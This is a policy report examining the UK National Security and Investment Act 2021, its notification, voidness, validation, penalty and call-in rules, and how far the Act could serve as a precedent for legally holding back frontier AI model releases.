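# The UK National Security and Investment Act 2021 as a precedent for holding back AI model releases

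## What the Act is, and what it would mean to hold back an AI model

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 ("the Act") lets UK ministers examine takeovers and other acquisitions of control for risks to national security. They can clear a deal, attach conditions to it, block it or unwind it. The Act came into force on 4 January 2022. In 17 sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence, buyers must notify the government of certain acquisitions and wait for clearance before completing them. A deal completed without clearance is void, meaning that in law it never took effect. The Act sets no minimum deal size and does not exempt British buyers, according to a client overview by the law firm Katten.

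Parliament wrote the Act to cover acquisitions of companies and assets, not the release of AI models. But the Act contains a kind of rule that British law lacks for AI models, one that makes a private party wait for the government's decision before doing something that may be hard to undo. How far that rule could apply to AI depends partly on where it came from and what problem it was meant to solve.

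### Merger review before 2021

Ministers could already intervene in mergers on security grounds under the Enterprise Act 2002, a law mainly about competition whose merger rules took effect in June 2003. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021), the government's commentary on the new law, describe how ministers could intervene. A minister who believed that a merger involved one of a short list of public interest considerations could issue an intervention notice. The list included national security, media plurality, the stability of the financial system and, by 2020, the capacity to deal with public health emergencies. The notice triggered an investigation by the Competition and Markets Authority, the competition regulator, after which the minister could accept promises from the parties or prohibit the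 deal.

Most mergers fell outside this power. Either the target needed a UK turnover above £70 million, or the merger had to create or enlarge a share of at least 25% in the supply of some good or service. A few special cases, such as mergers involving defence contractors that held confidential government information, could be reviewed without meeting either threshold. A takeover of a young company with a sensitive technology and hardly any customers could easily fail both tests. No one had to tell the government about a deal. Parties could voluntarily notify the competition regulator, but otherwise ministers had to find the merger themselves, and they generally had four months from when it was completed or became public to take the matter further.

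The government first addressed the threshold problem by reducing the £70 million figure to £1 million, from 11 June 2018, for targets in three fields: military and dual-use goods subject to export control, computer processing units, and quantum technology. It also changed the share test so that it was enough for the target to already have 25%. Previously, a buyer with no British business in the field could acquire a dominant British supplier without meeting the test, because the merger added nothing to the supplier's share.

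On 21 July 2020 a second pair of orders extended the same rules to artificial intelligence, cryptographic authentication and advanced materials. Ministers could therefore review the sale of a fairly small British AI company well before the Act came into force. But an AI research company with no revenue still fell below the £1 million threshold, so ministers could not review its sale unless it met the share test.

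### From Green Paper to Act

These orders were stopgaps. The government had proposed them, alongside long-term reform, in a Green Paper (an early consultation document) published on 17 October 2017. It published detailed plans for the long-term reform in a White Paper on 24 July 2018.

The regime in the White Paper differed from the one Parliament eventually passed. The business department, then called BEIS, published a draft policy statement with the White Paper, *National Security and Investment* (2018), in which all notification was voluntary. BEIS "encouraged" parties to notify it of deals that might raise concerns, and a senior minister could call in any deal that met the legal test, whether or not anyone had notified the government. After the 2019 general election, that December's Queen's Speech promised a bill. When the government responded to the White Paper consultation in autumn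 2020, it added mandatory notification for some transactions in specified sectors.

The 2018 plan would have let deals proceed unless ministers intervened. The 2020 plan instead required deals in the listed sectors to wait for approval. The Act as passed applies the second design to a defined class of acquisitions and the first to everything else within its scope. Anyone who wants to adapt the Act to AI therefore has to say which design they mean.

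The government introduced the Bill on 11 November 2020, it received Royal Assent on 29 April 2021, and most of it took effect on 4 January 2022. Ministers can call in deals completed on or after 12 November 2020, the day after the Bill's introduction, so buyers had little to gain from rushing a purchase through while Parliament debated.

In the 2018 draft, BEIS described the threat as hostile actors "using ownership of, or influence over, businesses and assets to harm the country". In one of its examples, a buyer gains control of a firm in a critical supply chain and then halts production, or threatens to. In another, a hostile state buys access to a sensitive site, which makes the site easier to sabotage. BEIS was also concerned about espionage and political leverage. On this analysis, a deal is dangerous when the target could do damage in the wrong hands, the deal gives somebody the means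 to do that damage, and the buyer may be inclined to do it.

BEIS also stated that the proposed powers would cover only national security threats that arise when someone gains control or influence over entities and assets. Some of the draft's legal tests changed before the Bill became law, but the focus on control did not.

With a powerful AI model, by contrast, the danger lies in what it enables its users to do, whoever they are, or in what it does without anyone intending it. The developer is usually not the hostile party, and there may be no buyer to investigate. Takeover reviewers spend much of their time asking who the acquirer is, but that question would be of little use in reviewing a model about to be released to millions of people.

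### Frontier models, releases and holds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level yet built. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology, so it is hard to regulate by its use, as medical devices and cars are. The term was part of British policy by the autumn of 2023. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a UK government paper for the international summit the government hosted that November, named misuse, loss of control and wider harms to society as the risks to manage. A model at the frontier in 2023 would be far behind it today, so a law that applies to frontier models needs a way to keep its definition up to date.

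In this report, release means making a model available outside the company that developed it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify such decisions, deployment covers releasing a system "to certain users" as well as applying it to particular tasks, and comes in many types and degrees. A developer may start with a few chosen customers. It may offer the model to the public as a service, through an app or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In both cases the model stays on computers that the developer controls or has contracted for, and the developer can restrict or withdraw access.

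A developer can also release a model by publishing its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, so a regulator's order to stop publishing them would probably do no good a week after release, whereas an order to stop offering a service still could.

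The two kinds of release are also close in capability. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. They performed about as well as the leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. These results cover only cyber skills, but if they hold more widely, a dangerous ability that first appears in a revocable service will fairly soon appear in an open-weight model that no one can revoke, quite possibly from a different developer in a different country.

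A hold is a legal bar on releasing a model until an authority clears it or a set time runs out. It is narrower than a ban because most models are expected to be released. It goes further than a duty to submit to testing, which a developer could meet and still release the model before anyone had read the results. A hold does not restrict the company's internal use of the model, which may include using it to build the next one.

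AI developers already have policies for holding back their own models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly set conditions under which the company commits to halt its deployment plans. Such a policy binds a company only as long as the company chooses to keep it. The company also decides whether the conditions have been met, even though it stands to lose money from a delay.

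### What the AI Security Institute does, and whether anyone can stop a release

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest thing Britain has to a reviewer of frontier models. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*, renamed it on 14 February 2025. Its more than 100 technical specialists test what the most advanced systems can do and how well their safeguards hold, often before release. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament of 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), reported that the institute was then evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

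AISI relies on developers agreeing to share their models. It has no legal power to make them do so, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. News reports on 24 September 2026 said the White House had asked the leading American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The next day, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Access resumed after 17 days, when the Trump administration dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither company broke British law by holding back, because no law required it to share anything. The episode showed that AISI's access depends on a foreign government as well as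 on the developers' goodwill.

A hold would require the power to stop a launch as well as access to the model. If AISI's testers found something alarming the day before a launch, they could tell the developer and ministers, but the developer could still go ahead. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments of safety differ. The committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers over model access, the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible release.

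So no UK body appears to have the power to stop the release of a frontier model on the ground that the model is dangerous. Regulators with narrower remits have some relevant powers. For instance, the data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, which might take a chatbot offline in Britain. But it can only make such an order for breaches of data protection law, so it could not use one against a model that handles personal data lawfully, even if that model were very good at hacking into power stations.

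*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical account, says that a clause ministers tabled in October would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. But *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the business secretary rejected calls for mandatory independent testing on 6 December. Powers to inspect and test would not require a model to wait for clearance.

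### Three things a precedent can offer

People who call the Act a precedent for such a rule may mean quite different things, and it could be a good precedent in only some of those senses.

Calling the Act a precedent may mean that it contains legal provisions a drafter could copy, whether or not the regime has worked well. These include a duty to notify, a bar on going ahead without clearance, deadlines for the minister, interim orders to freeze matters, and penalties for non-compliance. The question is whether they would suit AI models. A court can treat a share purchase as though it never happened, but it can't do the same with a file that 100,000 people have downloaded. The Act also covers deals that have some connection to the United Kingdom, whereas firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the committee describes those firms as beyond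 the UK's jurisdictional reach.

Or they may mean that the Act is evidence. Since January 2022 companies have had to wait for clearance, and the government must report on the regime every year. That record helps answer questions that would otherwise be left to guesswork, such as whether officials meet their deadlines and whether a power that ministers describe as exceptional is still used rarely once they have it. But the record covers deals, where buyers and sellers can allow for the wait by agreeing a later closing date in their contract. A developer racing to launch before a competitor has no such agreement with the competitor, so the same delay may harm it much more.

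The last sense in which the Act is a precedent is political. Parliament has accepted that ministers may make private companies in the AI sector wait, without showing that anyone has done anything wrong, because of a risk that may never materialise. This is a fair reply to the complaint that such a power would be alien to British law. The Act may not support much more than that, because Parliament agreed to a power over ownership, aimed at hostile buyers, after ministers had held a weaker version of it for nearly two decades. Nobody has held even a weaker version of the power to stop a model release. A minister who asked for that power could cite the Act to show that compulsory waiting is familiar, but would still have to make the case that models are dangerous enough to need it.

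## How the Act stops a deal before anyone reviews it

The Act's duty to wait for clearance applies before any official has heard of the deal. The buyer has to work out for itself whether the rules cover its purchase. If they do and the buyer completes the purchase without clearance, the purchase is void, even if no one in government has noticed.

### Which purchases a buyer must notify

Under sections 6 and 14 of the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the buyer alone must notify the minister before making a notifiable acquisition. Whether an acquisition is notifiable depends on what the target does and how large a stake the buyer will end up with.

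The target can be any kind of organisation, including a partnership or a trust, but it must carry on activities in the UK that ministers have listed in regulations. The regulations group these activities into the 17 sensitive sectors and define each sector, including AI, in some detail. Where the target is registered matters less than what it does in the UK. The government's guidance, *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, gives the example of an American company that supplies robotics parts to British customers and does nothing else in the UK. A buyer of that company would not have to notify the government.

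The buyer's stake counts when its holding of shares or votes rises above 25%, rises above 50%, or reaches 75%. Each crossing needs its own clearance. An investor who goes from 20% to 30% needs clearance, usually doesn't need it again to reach 40%, but does to reach 55%. The figures match British company law, where a holder of more than 25% of the votes can block a special resolution, which a company needs to change its constitution. Some organisations set their own voting thresholds, so the duty also covers a buyer whose new votes let it pass or block any class of resolution, whatever the percentage.

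A smaller stake can give its holder "material influence" over a company's policy, for instance if a 20% shareholder knows the industry so well that other shareholders follow its lead. The minister can review such a deal, but the buyer has no duty to notify it. The same applies to someone who buys a company's source code or algorithms but not the company itself. Ministers could extend the duty to asset purchases by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament would have to approve.

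These rules cover some transactions that the parties would not call takeovers. Suppose A buys 51% of B, which already owns 51% of C, which in turn owns 26% of D. If only D is in a listed sector, A must still notify, because control passes down an unbroken chain of majority stakes. A corporate group that moves a subsidiary from one of its holding companies to another may also have to notify, even if the ultimate owner doesn't change. A liquidator who takes over voting rights in a solvent company may have to notify too. A borrower, however, can usually pledge its shares to a lender without a notification, provided it keeps legal title to them.

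### What the notification contains, and when the clock starts

The *Prescribed Form and Content* regulations (2021), which ministers made under the Act, list 38 items that a mandatory notification must include. The buyer must describe the target's activities, name the sector, and state which threshold it expects to cross and when it expects to complete the deal. It must disclose any work the target has done for the government on defence, national security, law enforcement or infrastructure in the past five years. It must provide charts showing everyone who holds 5% or more of the target before and after the deal, with their nationalities. The buyer must also name its own main shareholders and any foreign government with a stake or a say in its decisions, and give the name and date of birth of every director.

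Most of this is about ownership, so a reviewer would learn very little from it about an AI model. A hold on releases would therefore need a new form focused on what the model can do and how the developer has tested it.

Buyers have to judge when to file. The guidance suggests waiting until there is a good faith intention to proceed. Agreed outline terms or financing might show this intention. If the buyer files earlier and the terms then change, the revised deal may count as a separate trigger event that the original clearance does not cover.

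After the buyer submits the form, the minister must decide "as soon as reasonably practicable" whether to accept it, and can reject it for failing to meet the formal requirements or for containing too little information. The screening period, in which the minister must clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment, lasts 30 working days and begins only on the day the buyer learns that the form has been accepted. The Investment Security Unit, the Cabinet Office team that runs the regime for the minister, aims to decide on the form within five working days, but the Act does not require it to. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), a law firm's note on the latest annual report, advises businesses to plan for longer waits before acceptance.

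Because the review period starts only when the reviewer accepts the paperwork, the total wait can be longer than the stated deadline. Anyone drafting a hold for AI models with a fixed review period would have to decide whether to start the clock the same way. Developers would presumably want it to start at submission, and testers would want it to start when they had working access to the model.

### A bar that needs no order

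Lawyers say a rule has suspensive effect when it bars a transaction from going ahead while clearance is pending. Three provisions give the Act this effect without any official having to intervene. Section 14 requires notice before the buyer gains control, section 13 voids a deal completed without approval, and section 32 makes completing one a crime.

An interim order temporarily stops the parties from acting in ways that would defeat the review, but the minister can make one only after calling the deal in. A regime that relied on such orders would work only if officials spotted each dangerous deal in time, which was the weakness of the old Enterprise Act powers. The bar under the mandatory rules protects the government even when it is overworked or inattentive.

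The bar applies only to completion. According to the guidance, the parties can do everything short of that, including negotiating, signing the contract and arranging the money, unless an interim order forbids it. *National Security And Investment Act 2021*, a page by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that parties to a deal that may need clearance must structure it so that it cannot complete before clearance arrives. In practice they make clearance a condition of the sale contract.

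The Act requires the minister to decide within the screening period, but a deal is not approved automatically if the minister fails to do so. Under section 13, the minister can approve a deal in three ways: by giving notice after screening that no further action will be taken, by issuing a final notification that clears the deal after a full assessment, or by making a final order that allows it on conditions. A buyer left waiting could ask a court to review the failure to decide, because section 49 covers failures to act as well as decisions, but could not safely complete the deal in the meantime. If Parliament copied section 13 for AI model releases, a hold would likewise last until someone lifted it, unless Parliament added an expiry date.

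Even a company about to run out of money has to wait for approval before it can be bought. In exceptional circumstances, officials may decide more quickly whether to call in a rescue deal for review, but a purchase completed without approval is still void.

Voluntary notification covers trigger events outside the mandatory rules, such as asset purchases, stakes that give only material influence, and deals in unlisted sectors. The buyer, the seller or the target can file. The minister has the same 30 working days after acceptance, but here the parties may complete the deal while they wait, unless an interim order stops them. If they do, they risk the minister later unwinding it.

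The parties may also decide not to file at all. The minister can then call in the deal within six months of becoming aware of it, but no later than five years after it took place. A party that files gains certainty, because the minister cannot reopen a cleared deal unless someone supplied false or misleading information.

### What happens to the shares, the votes and the money

The explanatory notes by the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy describe an unapproved notifiable acquisition as "void and of no legal effect". The seller therefore still owns the shares in law, even if the buyer has paid in full and the company has entered the buyer's name in its register of shareholders.

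The Act does not cover what happens to votes the buyer has cast, dividends it has received or the price it has paid, so other law has to. If the buyer never owned the shares, it had no right to vote them, and any resolution that depended on those votes is open to challenge. The buyer would presumably also have a claim to get back what it paid, but the seller may have spent the money.

The minister can still review a void purchase, because section 1 requires the minister to disregard the fact that it is void when deciding whether there is a trigger event to call in. The buyer also commits an offence under section 32, even though the purchase has no legal effect. If "void" were taken literally, the buyer would never have gained control, and there would be nothing for the minister to review or for a court to punish.

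A buyer can weigh a fine against the profit from closing early, but a void deal leaves the buyer without the shares it paid for. That also affects everyone who relies on the buyer's ownership. The buyer's lawyers cannot confirm that their client owns the shares, and a bank that lends against them has security over something its borrower does not own. A later purchaser will want proof of clearance before paying, and Shoosmiths' *The National Security and Investment Act 2021*, another law firm's guide, warns that a missing approval may cause commercial difficulties when the buyer sells. So lawyers, lenders and later purchasers check for approval before any money changes hands, without the government having to pay them.

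Voiding an unapproved deal deters buyers who want to own, borrow against or resell what they have bought. It does much less to deter a buyer who wants a few weeks' access to a company's technical files, because that buyer can copy the files and doesn't care about losing the shares.

The rule also applies to honest mistakes. A reasonable excuse is a defence to the criminal offence, but it does not make the deal valid, because section 13 makes no exception for good faith. The only exception, in section 6, is for an acquisition that the buyer could not possibly have notified beforehand. A company that reorganises its subsidiaries without realising that it needs clearance may find out years later, when a purchaser's lawyers review its records. By then it may have issued shares, taken out loans and passed resolutions on the assumption that the transfer was valid. Katten infers from the latest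 annual figures that parties are still finding old transactions that needed clearance.

### Three routes to retrospective validation

Sections 15 to 17 of the Act allow retrospective validation, a later approval that gives legal effect to a void deal. The law then treats the deal as if the minister had approved it before completion. Without this provision, a buyer who forgot to notify the government could leave a company's ownership permanently in doubt.

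The first route needs no application. Once the minister becomes aware of an unapproved notifiable acquisition, section 15 requires them to validate it or call it in within six months, rather than leave it void. The five-year limit on calling in completed deals does not apply here, so a buyer cannot avoid a call-in by keeping quiet until five years have passed.

Under section 16, anyone "materially affected" by a deal being void can apply for validation. That could be the buyer, the seller, the target or perhaps a bank. The application contains much the same information as a notification, but the applicant must also explain how the voidness affects it and, if it knows, why nobody notified the deal at the time. Once the minister accepts the application, they have the usual 30 working days and must either validate the deal or call it in. The minister can refuse to consider a repeat application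 if nothing material has changed since the last one.

Section 17 covers void acquisitions that the minister has called in by either of those routes. If the full assessment ends in a clearance, the minister must issue a validation notice with it. If it ends in a final order, the Act validates the parts of the acquisition that comply with the order, and the rest stays void.

Validation makes the deal legally valid, but the offence under section 32 still stands, so a company that reports its own mistake is supplying evidence against itself. It still has good reasons to report, because it needs valid title and the minister must take account of any steps towards putting things right when setting a penalty.

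Companies do appear to come forward. The government received 42 validation applications in the year to March 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys reports that the government also identified 42 potential offences of completing without approval that year. The two figures may match because almost every application discloses a deal completed without approval.

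### Offences and penalties

A buyer who completes a notifiable acquisition without approval, and without a reasonable excuse, commits an offence under section 32. The maximum sentence after a trial in a higher court is five years in prison, a fine, or both. Lower courts can impose prison terms of up to 12 months in Scotland, six months in Northern Ireland, and the general limit for magistrates at the time in England and Wales. The offence covers conduct abroad and buyers of any nationality. A director or other officer of a company is also guilty if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect.

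The minister can instead impose a civil penalty without going to court. For a business, the maximum is £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, counting the turnover of any business it owns or controls. The percentage therefore raises the maximum only for businesses with a turnover above £200 million. For anyone who is not a business, the maximum is £10 million.

The Act sets lower or additional maximums for some related offences:

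| Offence | Longest prison term | Highest fixed penalty for a business | Highest daily penalty for a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing without approval | 5 years | £10 million or 5% of turnover | None |
| Breaking an interim or final order | 5 years | £10 million or 5% of turnover | £200,000 or 0.1% of turnover |
| Ignoring a demand for information or attendance | 2 years | £30,000 | £15,000 |
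| Knowingly or recklessly giving false information | 2 years | £30,000 | None |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one applies. There is no daily penalty for completing a deal without approval, perhaps because the deal is void, which already gives the buyer a reason to put matters right quickly. Breaching an order has no such automatic consequence, so a daily penalty is needed to encourage compliance.

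The minister can impose a civil penalty only if satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard of proof, that the person has committed the offence. Nobody can face both a civil penalty and a prosecution for the same offence. Anyone who receives a penalty has 28 days to appeal to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland, and does not normally have to pay until the appeal is over.

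In practice the government starts with milder measures. Its *National Security and Investment Act 2021: guidance on compliance and enforcement* lists reminders, warning letters and improvement plans as possible first steps. Officials will usually consider referring only the most serious cases to the police. They may, however, increase a penalty to remove any profit the offender made from the breach.

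### An example: 30% of a company, and no notification

Suppose Alder, an engineering group with a worldwide turnover of £500 million, pays £20 million for 30% of Quillon, a British company in a listed sector. Alder held no Quillon shares before. Its lawyers misread the sector definition, so nobody notifies the government, and the sale completes in March.

Alder's stake went from nothing to 30%, crossing the 25% threshold, so the purchase needed clearance and is void without it. The seller still owns the 30%. If Alder had bought 20% in January and another 10% in March, only the March purchase would have crossed the threshold, and on the Act's wording the January purchase would be valid.

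In June, Quillon's directors propose changing the company's constitution by special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes cast. Alder votes its 30% against, all the other shareholders vote in favour, and the resolution fails. But Alder had no right to vote. If its votes do not count, the resolution passed unanimously. A court might have to decide whether the constitution changed.

Alder finds the mistake in September, when a bank asks for proof of clearance before lending against the shares. Alder applies for validation, as Quillon or the seller could have done. If the minister sees no risk, he or she should issue a validation notice within 30 working days of accepting the application. The law then treats Alder as having owned the shares since March, and its vote against the resolution would presumably stand.

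The minister might call the deal in instead. If a final order then capped Alder's stake at 25%, the purchase would become valid up to that limit and the other 5% would stay void. If the order blocked the whole deal, Alder would own nothing and would have to try to recover its £20 million from the seller.

The offence is Alder's, because section 32 applies to the person who gains control. Quillon and the seller have not committed it, but an Alder director whose neglect led to the missed filing might have. Validation does not change this. The minister, or a court if there were a prosecution, would decide whether bad legal advice was a reasonable excuse. If it was not, the civil penalty could reach £25 million, £5 million more than Alder paid for the shares.

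## What the minister can do, and how long a review takes

The minister can call in a deal for a full national security assessment even if nobody has notified it, so the call-in power covers many more deals than the duty to notify does.

The Act gives this power to "the Secretary of State". Since 2023 that term has included the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office.

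### The call-in power

Under section 1 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the minister can call in a trigger event for review if they reasonably suspect that it has taken place, or that somebody is arranging or contemplating it. They must also reasonably suspect that it has created, or may create, a risk to national security.

The word "may" makes this test easy to meet. The government's May 2024 statement on the call-in power under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* gives the example of a British investor buying 49% of a British start-up that uses AI. The investor has no known ties to a hostile state, but its fund structure makes it unclear who ultimately owns it, and the technology could have military uses. The minister may call in this deal to find out more, without evidence that the investor means any harm.

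Under section 12, holding an option to buy shares does not by itself show that a purchase is in contemplation. The minister must consider all the circumstances, including how likely the holder is to use the option. A similar power over AI models would need a rule like this, because developers train models that they may never release.

The notice goes to the buyer and, if the deal concerns a company, to that company. The minister can also send it to others, and the explanatory notes by the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy suggest the seller, a third party the deal significantly affects, or a regulator.

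The minister can call in a planned deal at any time before it happens. For a completed deal, the limits are six months from when the minister became aware of it and five years from when it took place, whichever ends first. The five-year limit does not protect a buyer who completed a notifiable acquisition without approval. There are two other exceptions:

- If false or misleading information materially affected a decision, the minister can revoke the decision. Both limits then fall away, and the minister has six months from discovering the falsehood to call the deal in.
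- For deals completed between 12 November 2020 and the Act's commencement on 4 January 2022, the five years run from commencement. The minister can therefore call in these older deals until 3 January 2027, subject to the six-month limit.

### When the six months begin

The six-month limit was at issue in a dispute over FTDI, a company registered in Glasgow that designs semiconductors for USB connections. FTDI Holding, a British company owned by Chinese funds, acquired 80.2% of FTDI on 7 December 2021, four weeks before the Act came into force.

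In 2022 a case worker in the Investment Security Unit investigated another potential buyer of FTDI. She checked the public company register, which showed that FTDI Holding had controlled at least 75% of the shares since December 2021. She was not looking for FTDI Holding's purchase, and she closed her case when the other deal fell through. The unit's director became aware of the purchase on 23 May 2023. The minister called it in on 22 November 2023, the last day of the six-month limit if that period began in May.

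FTDI Holding argued that the six months began in 2022, when the case worker saw the register. The government replied that only the minister's personal knowledge counted, and he had first heard of the purchase on 20 November 2023. In *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025), the High Court rejected the government's argument because it would let a change of minister prolong the period. The court held that the unit's knowledge counts as the minister's, but that other departments' knowledge counts only if they pass it on.

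The court still ruled against the buyer. It held that officials are "aware" of a trigger event only when they know that it has happened and realise that it may need investigation. The case worker had seen the evidence but had not made the connection. The court reasoned that government knows of a very large number of trigger events, nearly all of them harmless. If knowing about an event were enough to start the time limit, the power could expire before anyone saw a reason to use it.

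The six-month limit therefore protects buyers if officials delay acting on a problem they have recognised, but not if they overlook it. A regulator of AI releases would face this difficulty more often, because it would probably hear of every major model on launch day but might take months to discover that one had a dangerous ability. Parliament would need to decide whether the time limit ran from the launch or from the discovery.

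### The statement that guides the power

Before calling anything in, the minister must publish a statement of how he or she expects to use the power. Sections 3 and 4 require the minister to consult on a draft and lay the statement before Parliament. If either House rejects it within 40 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks, the minister must withdraw it, but call-ins already made under it remain valid. The minister must review the statement at least every five years.

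The minister must have regard to the statement before calling in a deal, but section 1 says that nothing in the statement limits the power to do so. A buyer could complain that the minister ignored the statement, but could not defeat a call-in just by showing that the deal fell outside the categories it describes. The minister can therefore respond to a threat that the drafters did not foresee, but investors have somewhat less certainty.

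The current statement covers the target, the buyer and the degree of control the buyer gains. Under it, the minister will judge a completed deal by the risk at the time of the call-in decision, rather than when the deal was completed. A purchase that looked harmless can therefore become a concern later. Paul, Weiss' *UK court rules no right to fair value compensation*, a law firm's note, gives the example of LetterOne, an investment company with Russian ultimate owners. Its ownership of Upp, a British broadband company, became a security concern after sanctions were imposed.

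AI developers would find it hard to plan under a rule like this. Users can discover new ways to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model long after its release, so a later review could reach a different conclusion about a model that had not changed.

### The review clock

If the 30 working days of screening end in a call-in, the assessment period begins on the day the buyer receives the notice. It has up to three parts:

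| Stage | Length | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 30 working days | The government has accepted the filing |
| Initial assessment | 30 working days | The minister has called the deal in |
| Additional assessment | 45 working days | The minister reasonably believes that there is a risk and needs more time to assess it |
| Further extensions | No maximum | The minister has found a risk, and the buyer agrees in writing |

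Without an agreed extension, the total is 30 + 30 + 45 = 105 working days, or 21 working weeks. The exact total is 104 days, because the day of the call-in notice counts towards both screening and assessment. Public holidays add to the calendar time.

The time officials take to accept the filing comes on top of this. *More screenings but fewer interventions*, an analysis of the official figures by the law firm Macfarlanes, gives a median of 11 working days for mandatory notifications in 2025–26. That would bring the total to 116 working days, or just over 23 weeks.

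Under section 24, the minister can also pause the assessment period by issuing an information notice, which demands documents or answers, or an attendance notice, which requires someone to give evidence. The pause begins on the day the minister tells the parties about the notice and ends on the day the minister confirms that the recipient has complied or that the deadline has passed. Katten's *National security meets investment* notes that neither notice pauses the screening period.

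A recipient cannot pause the review period indefinitely by refusing to answer a formal notice. But the minister chooses the deadline for answering and can send more than one notice, provided each demand is proportionate. Officials can also ask for information informally without pausing the review period, since section 24 applies only to formal notices.

Suppose officials take 11 working days to accept a filing and the case uses all 105 working days of review. During the assessment, two information notices each stop the clock for 10 working days, and the buyer agrees to one extension of 20 working days. The buyer then waits 11 + 105 + 20 + 20 = 156 working days, which is more than 31 weeks.

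An extension requires the buyer's agreement but not the seller's, even if the seller urgently needs the money. Before agreeing to one, the minister must be satisfied that the deal creates a risk, and must need the time to decide whether to make a final order or what to put in it. If the buyer refuses, the minister may have to choose quickly between clearing a deal that he or she considers risky and restricting it, so a buyer who hopes to negotiate mild conditions has good reason to allow more time.

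The FTDI review took almost a year, from the call-in on 22 November 2023 to the minister's final order on 5 November 2024. Without any pauses, the initial and additional periods would have ended in early March 2024. Pauses and agreed extensions must account for the other eight months.

Even 21 weeks would be a long time in AI. AISI measured that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, so anyone might be able to download an open-weight model with similar cyber skills by the time a full review of a closed model ended.

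### What happens if the minister misses a deadline

While the Bill was before the House of Lords, several members wanted deals to be cleared automatically if the minister did not respond in time. Parallel Parliament's *National Security and Investment Bill Debate* (2021) records two proposed amendments. Lady Noakes's would have cleared any notified deal that the minister had not called in within 30 working days, and Lord Hodgson's would have done so only for voluntary notifications. Lady Hayter pointed to the rules on clinical trials of medicines, under which a trial counts as authorised if the regulator does not respond within 60 days.

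The government refused. Its spokeswoman, Baroness Bloomfield, argued that the Bill already required the minister to act in time, and that many businesses would not want to complete a deal until they were sure they had clearance. Lady Noakes replied that the Bill did not provide for a minister who failed to act. She was right, and the Act does not provide for it either, so a buyer in a mandatory case must keep waiting if the minister misses the deadline. The Act also does not specify whether the minister can still call the deal in after the deadline.

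If the minister missed the deadline for a full assessment, they would seem to lose the power to block the deal or impose conditions, because section 26 allows a final order only "during the assessment period" and section 2 allows only one call-in for each trigger event. But a notifiable acquisition would still need approval to be valid. An interim order might also remain in force, because it ends only when the minister decides the case or revokes the order, or on a date the order sets. The buyer would presumably have to ask a court to make the minister issue the clearance.

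So far the gap seems to have mattered little, at least at the screening stage. The Cabinet Office reported that for every deal notified in 2024–25, ministers decided on time whether to clear it or call it in, and Macfarlanes found the same for 2025–26. The gap could matter more for AI, where reviewers might find halfway through their tests that they needed different ones. Under a clinical-trials rule, the developer could then release the model before the reviewers had finished.

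### Interim orders

Section 25 lets the minister make an interim order during the assessment period to prevent, reverse or limit "pre-emptive action", meaning anything that might prejudice the review or its outcome. For example, the parties might finish the deal and share the target's secrets while the review is under way.

The order can require or prohibit actions, appoint someone to supervise, and forbid recipients to disclose its contents. The explanatory notes give two examples: an order that stops a purchase from completing, and one that reverses steps already taken to merge two businesses. The minister does not have to publish an interim order.

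In the FTDI case, the interim order came on 23 May 2024, six months after the call-in. It barred FTDI and its owner from taking steps that might undermine a final order and required them to submit statements of compliance. The purchase had gone through more than two years earlier, so the order could only prevent further harm.

To make an interim order, the minister needs no finding about national security beyond the suspicion behind the call-in, but must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate for protecting the review. This low threshold makes the power one of the most useful parts of the Act for anyone designing a hold on AI models. If a regulator had a reasonable suspicion about a model, publishing the weights would be an obvious form of pre-emptive action, because no later decision could undo it.

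Interim and final orders can control conduct abroad, but only by British nationals and residents, organisations formed under British law, and anyone doing business in the UK. An order modelled on this could probably bind an American company that sells access to its models in Britain, but it could not bind a foreign laboratory that has no British business and posts its weights on a website hosted overseas.

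### From suspicion to a finding

The minister needs more certainty as the review goes on:

| Step | What the minister must think about the risk | What else the minister must consider |
|---|---|---|
| Call-in | Reasonably suspects that there is or may be a risk | The published statement |
| Interim order | Nothing beyond the call-in test | Whether the order is necessary and proportionate to protect the review |
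| 45 more working days | Reasonably believes that a risk has arisen or would arise | Whether further assessment requires the time |
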